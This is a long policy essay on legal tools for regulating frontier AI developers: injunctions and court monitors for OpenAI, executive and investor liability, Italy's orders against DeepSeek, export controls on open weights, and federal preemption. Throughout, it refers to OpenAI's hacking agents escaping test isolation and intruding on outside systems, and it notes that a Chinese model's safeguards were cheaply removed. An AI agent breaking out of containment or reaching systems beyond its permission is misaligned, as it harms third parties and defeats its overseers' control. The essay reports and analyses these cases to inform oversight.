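An injunction can change what OpenAI does even if the fine is trivial. Suppose a judge forbids tests of hacking agents until an outside expert confirms that they can't reach the internet, and this delays a new model by two months. If the model would have added 10% to annual revenue of $30 billion, the delay costs $500 million, equal to 200,000 maximum fines under the Unfair Competition Law. The company can reduce that cost by fixing the problem sooner.

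A judge can issue a temporary injunction before trial if the case looks strong and waiting would cause serious harm. In April 2026, a woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) requested a hearing on 13 April.

The court orders that people seek against AI companies are often hard to write. Bloomberg Government reports that, in what appears to be the same woman's lawsuit, she wants a judge to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. The judge would have to decide whether "therapy" includes advice about a bad day at work, and then determine whether OpenAI was complying when its model produces different answers each time.

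In California's case, too, a court order could be too vague or too rigid. An order to "test your models safely" would be too vague, because OpenAI wouldn't know what to do and the state couldn't prove a violation. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order for this reason. The order told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data-security programme, but gave no clear standard for judging whether the company had complied. An order to keep all test computers off the internet, on the other hand, would be too rigid. It would stop harmless experiments, and agents might still escape through an employee's laptop.

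A judge could instead order a procedure:

- OpenAI writes an isolation plan before each test of hacking agents, and an outside expert tries to break out of the test environment.
- Staff who don't work on the test watch the agents' connections and can stop the test.
- OpenAI keeps all logs and tells the state within 24 hours if an agent gets out.

Lawyers can check whether these things happened without predicting how a model will behave. A court-appointed monitor usually does this checking. The company pays the monitor, who can interview staff, read internal records and report to the judge. A court could also let the monitor choose the dates and subjects to examine, which METR couldn't do at OpenAI.

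Monitors don't always succeed. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, went on probation in 2017 after a jury convicted it of felonies connected with a gas explosion that killed eight people. A monitor and an unusually active judge, William Alsup, oversaw the company. In 2018 its equipment started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. After the fire, Alsup proposed that PG&E inspect its whole grid and remove any tree that could fall on a line. PG&E replied that this could cost up to $150 billion, and Alsup didn't impose the full plan. When probation ended in 2022, he called the company "a continuing menace to California".

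A judge in an AI case would have less expertise to draw on than Alsup had. Engineers have understood power lines for a century, but nobody has much experience containing a thousand agents that can hack. The penalty for disobeying an injunction may also be small. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for intentionally violating one is up to $6,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so the total for a year could reach about $2.2 million. A judge can also hold people in contempt and sometimes jail them until they comply, which would probably worry executives more.

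### The promises OpenAI made to restructure

California already had an agreement with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. To turn its business into a more conventional company, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, not to object. They used this leverage, and in September 2025, after a teenager's suicide, they told OpenAI in a joint letter that the recent deaths were "unacceptable", according to Beecher Local's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* (2025).

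They allowed the restructuring that October, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to make advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards or stop the company from releasing a model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement as binding and says the committee must review each model's safety and security.

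These terms go much further than SB 53, which doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. But stopping a release wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, because the main model was still unreleased. The committee could have helped only by examining how OpenAI tested its models, and outsiders don't know whether it did so. They may find out through the lawsuit, because Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant. Records of what the committee asked and what managers told it would show whether the agreement changed anything.

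The attorneys general had most of their leverage before they approved the deal. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May to revisit it because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Undoing the deal would be difficult, since investors have paid billions for their shares. Bonta could more easily ask a court to enforce particular promises, or negotiate stricter ones to settle the current case. Either would help only with OpenAI, because Google, Meta and Anthropic didn't begin as charities and so never needed this kind of permission.

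### Suing the executives

California's complaint doesn't name Altman as a defendant, but it leaves room to add up to 100 people or companies later. Florida is suing him over ChatGPT, and its Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable for what the state calls "reckless and willful" conduct.

To hold an executive personally liable when a company breaks the law, the state usually has to show that the executive took part in the wrongdoing, ordered it, or knew about it and had the power to stop it. An email in which Altman approved a test after engineers warned that it wasn't isolated would be strong evidence, much stronger than a general preference for growth over safety.

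Some safety laws are stricter. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because rats had got into a food warehouse. He hadn't caused the problem, but he had the authority to fix it and didn't, and he was fined $250. A more serious case followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at the coal executive Don Blankenship's company. In 2016 he was sentenced to a year in prison for conspiring to break mine-safety rules.

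Personal liability gives executives a reason to prevent a disaster even if they expect to leave before it happens. But companies usually promise to cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so executives may never pay a civil judgment with their own money. Threats of prison can also backfire, because safety staff may stop writing down their worries and good people may refuse to take responsibility for dangerous work.

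A narrower rule might work better. Since 2002, the heads of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A legislature could similarly require a senior officer at each frontier developer to certify that the company's hacking tests meet its isolation standards. The officer would be liable for lying or failing to check, but not for every surprising thing a model does.

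### What investors can demand

Securities law gives investors a separate way to sue, and it can cost a company far more than penalties under SB 53. It is about to matter more for AI because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was expected to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

A company that sells shares must first publish a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement is misleading about something important, investors who bought the shares can recover much of their loss without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show they investigated properly. Suppose a developer raises $20 billion and leaves out of its statement 50 serious incidents in which it lost control of its agents.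 If the shares lose a quarter of their value when the incidents become known, investors could claim up to $5 billion, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause.

Bankers and lawyers therefore have a strong reason to ask about incidents that SB 53 doesn't require a company to report. But securities law punishes a company for hiding a risk while letting it take almost any risk that it discloses. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes an amended filing of 10 November in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning would find it hard to claim later that they were misled, but people living near the catastrophe would not have agreed to the risk.

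Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under Delaware law, they must show that the directors made no good-faith attempt to monitor a major risk or ignored clear warnings. Boeing's shareholders brought such a case after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, arguing that the board had no proper system for hearing about aircraft safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which Boeing's insurers paid to the company, not to the victims' families. The case still gives directors of AI companies a reason to ask for regular safety reports and to read them.

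OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the public interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so someone whose hospital was attacked by an AI agent couldn't use it. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### Are some developers too important to punish?

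A court may hesitate to damage a company that the military, hospitals and thousands of other businesses rely on. American officials have admitted having this worry about banks. In 2012 HSBC paid about $1.9 billion over money laundering and avoided a criminal conviction. The following year the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them without hurting the economy.

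Boeing is a closer comparison because it makes both airliners and weapons. Prosecutors gave it more chances to settle a criminal fraud charge over the 737 MAX than most small companies would get. It first settled in 2021, and in 2024 prosecutors said it had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The government made another deal in 2025 and dropped the charge.

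Repeat offending is common among big companies. In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. This doesn't prove that settlements fail, since a company with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to break the law than one with 200. But large fines don't always prevent further violations. Facebook agreed to an FTC privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Its shares rose when news of the fine came out, and in 2023 the FTC accused it of violating the replacement order.

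The fear that punishment will destroy an important company looks exaggerated. People often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction in 2002. But the lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined convictions of publicly traded American companies from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. PG&E kept supplying electricity to millions of homes through a felony conviction, a bankruptcy and the manslaughter pleas. The government's export order in June kept Anthropic's Fable model offline for 19 days, and a few months later Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares.

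Research on what deters companies also favours closer supervision over bigger fines. In a 2016 review of studies on corporate crime, the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found the best results where authorities combined approaches such as inspections, education and penalties. They found little consistent evidence that punishment alone worked. The studies mostly concern ordinary offences such as pollution and unsafe workplaces, so they may not apply well to five rich companies competing with each other. Still, a judge choosing between a $100 million fine and three years of a competent monitor should probably choose the monitor, and fine the company if it obstructs the monitor's work.

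Judges can also restrict the unlawful conduct and leave the rest of the business alone. An order for OpenAI to stop testing hacking agents wouldn't interrupt ChatGPT for any customer. It would let OpenAI's competitors catch up, but that is part of the deterrent. A court could reduce the unfairness by holding every developer that had a similar incident to the same standard.

A company that deserves a very large fine but can't spare the cash could pay in shares, as the law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981. A developer worth $500 billion could issue new shares worth $5 billion to a fund for victims without touching its cash, staff or safety budget. The existing owners would bear the cost by owning about 1% less of the company. California's suit isn't known to ask for anything like this, and a legislature would probably have to authorize it.

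## Can national rules reach development in other countries?

A San Francisco judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models because OpenAI has its offices, staff and bank accounts nearby. The same order would have little effect on DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, unless DeepSeek wanted something that an American court could take away. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are from outside the United States, three of them from China.

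### Three legal hooks

A government needs some connection to a developer before it can regulate it. There are three main ones.

- **Where the company is established.** The state can question the staff, seize the assets and stop a release before it happens.
- **Where the computers are.** The state can inspect a data centre or shut it down, even if a foreign company is renting it.
- **Where people buy or use the model.** The state can fine the seller or keep it out of the market, even if the company and its computers are elsewhere.

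Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is established. The act also covers foreign AI systems if their output is used in the EU. A company in Tokyo that scores loan applications for a bank in Milan is therefore covered, even if nobody in Italy logs in to its system. The rule on output applies only to finished systems, not to the models inside them.

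SB 53 is less clear because the California Legislature defined a frontier developer by what it has trained, with no geographic test. In *SB 53* (2025), Clifford Chance interprets the law as affecting developers that make a frontier model available to Californians, which would make it a market rule too. But SB 53 also has duties for models that a company uses only internally, and for those California probably has to rely on the company's presence in the state.

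Neither the EU's compute threshold nor California's would have covered the model behind the chatbot that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that the model, V3, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The usual estimate of training compute multiplies those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so SB 53 wouldn't have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had trained it in California.

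American export controls apply to American technology wherever it goes. They can restrict transfers to foreign people as well as to foreign countries (Cremean, 2026). The rule behind June's letter to Anthropic covers exports, "reexports" and transfers within a foreign country, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A reexport happens when, say, a British company passes American technology to a partner in Brazil. In practice, though, the letter worked because Anthropic is an American company.

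### Italy's order against DeepSeek

A regulator can fine a foreign company whose chatbot breaks local law, but if the company runs the chatbot on its own servers, it may have no assets in the country to seize. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. Two years later the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million, said earlier fines hadn't changed its conduct, and began looking at whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

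The regulator can also order the company to stop. Italy did this to OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI itself blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they handled Italians' data. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

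The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could keep using it and the website still worked. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the authority then wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the offence. It couldn't order them to block the site, because Italian law allows such orders for pirated football and illegal betting but not for privacy violations. The association, which doesn't include the biggest providers, said it was open to talks but did not block the site.

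Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had more success. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the authority ended the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) adds that the authority did so without finding a violation or imposing a fine.

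DeepSeek told one Italian regulator, the Garante, that European law didn't apply to it, but later negotiated with another, most likely because the second regulator's demands were easier to meet. Adding a warning to a website is simple, whereas satisfying the Garante might have meant changing where DeepSeek stored its data and who could see it. If a company has no local assets to seize but wants customers in a country, that country can probably still get small concessions from it, but larger ones will be much harder to get.

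Italy could have got further by regulating the companies between DeepSeek and its users. Apple and Google control the app stores, and both have a lot to lose in Europe. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to them as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Act is less useful here. It makes many foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU, but a developer that ignores the act can ignore that duty too. The law firm Freshfields notes that the act's duties for importers and distributors apply to AI systems and not to general-purpose models, so there may be no European importer to hold responsible for the model.

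### Who pays when a company stays away?

A foreign company can also comply by not offering its product. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main complaint was that it couldn't get a clear answer on whether data-protection law allowed it to train models on Europeans' public posts.

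The models came out that September as Llama 3.2, under a licence that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights over them, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them. An American start-up could therefore build an app on Llama and sell it in Paris, where a local start-up couldn't legally build the same app. Meta lost little, since it was giving the models away. The restriction mainly hurt European developers, although some Europeans may have been glad that Meta was waiting before it trained on their posts.

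Suddenly withdrawing a service is worse than launching it late. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's order against ChatGPT. Output then recovered, and use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. People seem to have adapted quickly, partly by evading the order.

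American rules can burden foreigners in the same way. The law firm HSF Kramer says Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the June letter, complained that its Canadian teams had lost access. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' nationality, which might let it keep serving Americans if the government issued a similar order. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*).

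Large markets can demand more of companies without driving them away. If European sales earn a developer €2 billion a year and European rules cost it €100 million, it will comply. Switzerland has about 2% of the EU's population, so at the same rate its customers would bring in €40 million. If Switzerland wrote its own rules and they also cost €100 million, the developer would do better to leave. Copying the EU's rules would be much safer for Switzerland, because the developer would already have paid for most of the compliance work.

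### Weights that anyone can download

Banning a foreign company achieves even less once it has published its model's weights. Someone in Milan who downloaded DeepSeek's weights in January 2025 could run them without sending any data to China. The Garante's order didn't affect that copy, and nobody could delete it remotely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also points out that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further.

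American companies now use many such models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined their use at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes much of the evidence. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. DoorDash said it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

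The two committee chairs, both Republicans, reached five main conclusions.

- Chinese open-weight models are common in the American economy, but much of their use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models.
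- China is distributing the models deliberately so that other countries come to depend on them.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The evidence on tracking is convincing. Anysphere built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an outside developer recognized it. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading model library over a year. That figure is weaker evidence, because one company may download a model hundreds of times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people.

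The chairs compare this with Huawei, whose network equipment Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison exaggerates how hard it would be to switch models, which doesn't require physical work on equipment. DoorDash said one deeply embedded model could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company does need to know which model it is running, which may be difficult if a supplier has renamed it.

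The security finding suggests that restricting American models may gain little time. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

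### Where controls can still work

Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list mainly restricts what people can send to a company. It doesn't stop an American from downloading what the company gives away. Commerce has a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. The ban didn't penalize people who kept using copies they already had.

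Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work after that "only at the right chokepoints". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours placing controls on the firms that provide access to models. This makes sense for the largest models, which most businesses will run on rented computers because a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. A government can order a cloud company to stop hosting a model, but it can't easily find a criminal running a smaller one at home.

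The House chairs would mostly regulate users of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" showing which models a product contains. These rules are enforceable because users such as power companies are easy to locate and already have a regulator. The rules would protect a power company from flaws in a model it uses, but not from an attacker using the same model.

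Only the developer's home government is well placed to stop the publication of model weights. The American rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not open ones, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that China was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. China might impose them for commercial reasons, but the effect on foreign attackers would be similar to that of restrictions imposed for security reasons.

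### Would strict rules drive developers abroad?

In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Senator Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. His argument is strong for rules that depend on where a company does business, but weaker for rules about internal testing, because a company could test in one country and sell in another.

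Some moves are easy. A company can change its state of incorporation with some paperwork and a shareholder vote, and OpenAI has announced data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Moving the whole business is much harder. Researchers have homes and families, investors want familiar courts, and an American company that reincorporates abroad with the same owners usually remains American for tax purposes. A data centre in the Emirates also needs American chips, and the US government can refuse to license their export.

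A company's threat to leave isn't good evidence that it will. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and the company has since signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California's SB 53 took effect, but complying costs them so little that this is weak evidence they would stay under stricter rules.

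Other industries provide better evidence, though none of it is about frontier AI. In a 2017 review of research on environmental rules, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that the rules had small effects on where companies put their factories, mostly in heavily polluting industries. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in US ones after the EU's data-protection law took effect. Strict rules may therefore do more to discourage new companies than to make established ones move.

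Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, which brought it closer to American investors and customers. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. Manus was small and didn't train frontier models, but its case suggests that access to capital and customers can matter more to a company than staying in its home country, and that the home country may still claim authority over a company that leaves.

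### Training in several places at once

Another weakness of rules based on the location of computers is that developers can split one training run between sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. The sites normally need very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo that let eight groups of chips train a small language model with 500 times less communication.

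The start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model on computers in five countries. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. The run shows that training across borders is possible, but not that it can be done at the frontier.

Developers can avoid a rule that applies to each data centre separately by spreading a training run across countries, but this doesn't work against SB 53 or the EU AI Act, which count the total computing wherever it takes place. Prime Intellect, which organizes such runs, is a San Francisco company, so California could regulate it even if every computer were abroad. A large run by volunteers with no company in charge would be difficult to regulate.

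### What regulators could do together

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International showed banking regulators the danger of gaps in supervision between countries. It had holding companies in Luxembourg, a large business in the Cayman Islands and its main offices in London, and no single supervisor was responsible for all of it. Regulators closed it in 1991 after finding massive fraud. The next year the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, agreed that each international bank should have a capable home authority supervising it as a whole, and that other countries could restrict a bank without one.

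Under mutual recognition, an AI developer's home regulator would inspect its training and internal tests, and other governments would rely on that work. The developer would not have to repeat the same checks in every country, and the inspections would cover the period before release, which the EU AI Act mostly leaves out. But the United States has no supervisor with a legal duty to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic, so European regulators would have no American inspections to rely on.

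Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A similar arrangement between countries could let a developer file one report that several governments receive.

Recognition of other countries' approvals can work well in aviation, but it sometimes fails. Under a 1944 treaty, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European officials later ran their own review before letting it fly again. Recognition saves work only while regulators trust one another, so they also need the power to act alone when they lose that trust.

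Accident investigation rules may be the most useful part of aviation regulation to copy. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft has a right to take part. Under a similar agreement for AI, German investigators looking into the website hijacking linked to OpenAI's agents could have asked an American counterpart for the agents' logs, instead of relying on what OpenAI chose to publish.

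British and American government institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and a wider network of institutes has run joint exercises since. If five governments each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, the developer would wait 150 days, while a joint test could take 30. But the governments would have to trust each other with secret test questions, and they might still disagree about what result was acceptable.

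None of this reaches a country that doesn't want to take part. As an incentive, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had checked and approved their rules for frontier developers. Chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods on nuclear suppliers' lists have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

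The 2024 proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing, and it acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken its case. The modest training compute of most 2026 Claude models suggests that this is already happening. A country shut out of the chip market would find it harder to train the best models and run them for millions of users, but it might still train a dangerous one.

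## Which governments may make these rules, and what limits them?

Three American states have frontier AI laws, but Congress has not passed one. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (this is called preemption), so Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. It could also stop the states from regulating AI without setting national rules, as it nearly did in 2025.

### From a moratorium to a bargain

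In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that negotiators cut the period to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed protections of its own, so the margin doesn't show that 99 senators oppose national rules.

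Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

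A president can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. By the end of November 2026, it hadn't won such a ruling. It may not have needed a ruling in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the 2024 act. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed that act once before anyone sued, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only reason they replaced it.

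In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would place federal duties much like those in SB 53 on frontier developers and require outside verification every six months. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how people offer and use AI.

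The Future of Privacy Forum expected this clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, but it could also affect other state laws. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating use or development. Three years is also a long time in this industry, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 216 in that time.

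### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The two sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
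| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

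A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those minimums would address the biggest weakness of SB 53, which lets developers choose how much to promise. The federal bill also drops the injury requirement that kept the Hugging Face intrusion from counting as a loss of control in California. OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion under the bill if the main model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

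The spending test covers a rich laboratory with few sales, but only if it has also crossed the compute threshold. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If efficiency keeps improving, the power to lower it would be more useful, because developers will need less compute to train equally capable models.

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. A licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough. It would see unredacted records, report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. But the developer would still choose and hire its verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct.

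The standard that verifiers would apply is lenient. Precautions are "acceptable" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer whose model carries an expected harm of $1 billion a year but brings benefits worth $10 billion would pass without buying a $100 million precaution that would halve the risk. Under negligence law, a court would consider whether the precaution was worth its cost, which is a better test. The under secretary might be able to correct this in the minimum requirements.

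**Penalties.** Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that ignored a duty for 250 days could owe $250 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue, but they could not pursue a violation if the federal attorney general sued over it.

The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show the evidence. Until the secretary made the order final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds.

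A ban as short as the June controls on Anthropic's models could therefore end before any judge had jurisdiction over it, though the secretary would have to state a preliminary basis for it. The bill would also forbid federal officials from using any other law against a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to get around that by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

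ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a better procedure, in which an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. ARI also criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no route to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could still report an incident through the bill's public channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

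### Which state laws would go?

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California could argue that SB 53 isn't "new" because it has applied since January 2026.

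States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, so California's suit against OpenAI and an injured user's negligence claim could continue. States could also protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

The bill would bar states from requiring reports of incidents involving any "AI model", but its federal reporting duty would cover only models above 10^26 operations. California couldn't require incident reports about the smaller Claude models, and federal law wouldn't require them either.

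Trahan has since changed position. On 19 November she published a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later.

H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. H.R. 9925 will expire with this Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to enact a bill. In *The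 New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour a lighter bill.

### One national rule or fifty?

A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest large state effectively sets the rule for everyone. SB 53 therefore affects people in Ohio, though only Californians elected the legislators who wrote it. The federal government also has classified intelligence, expert testers and the power to negotiate with other countries, none of which California has. And if 20 states each set their own reporting deadline and definition of an incident, a company would spend the first days of an emergency working out with lawyers what it had to report to each state.

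That burden is still mostly hypothetical for frontier developers because the three state laws are so similar. A small firm selling hiring software under many different use-based laws is more likely to face it, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't help that firm much.

The case for letting states make these rules is that Congress can copy their laws and learn from their mistakes. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, California, New York and Illinois couldn't have enforced their frontier laws, and Congress would have had much less to copy. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the June draft closely tracks those laws, and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Legislators also know that an injury requirement is a mistake because California tried one and it failed within eight months.

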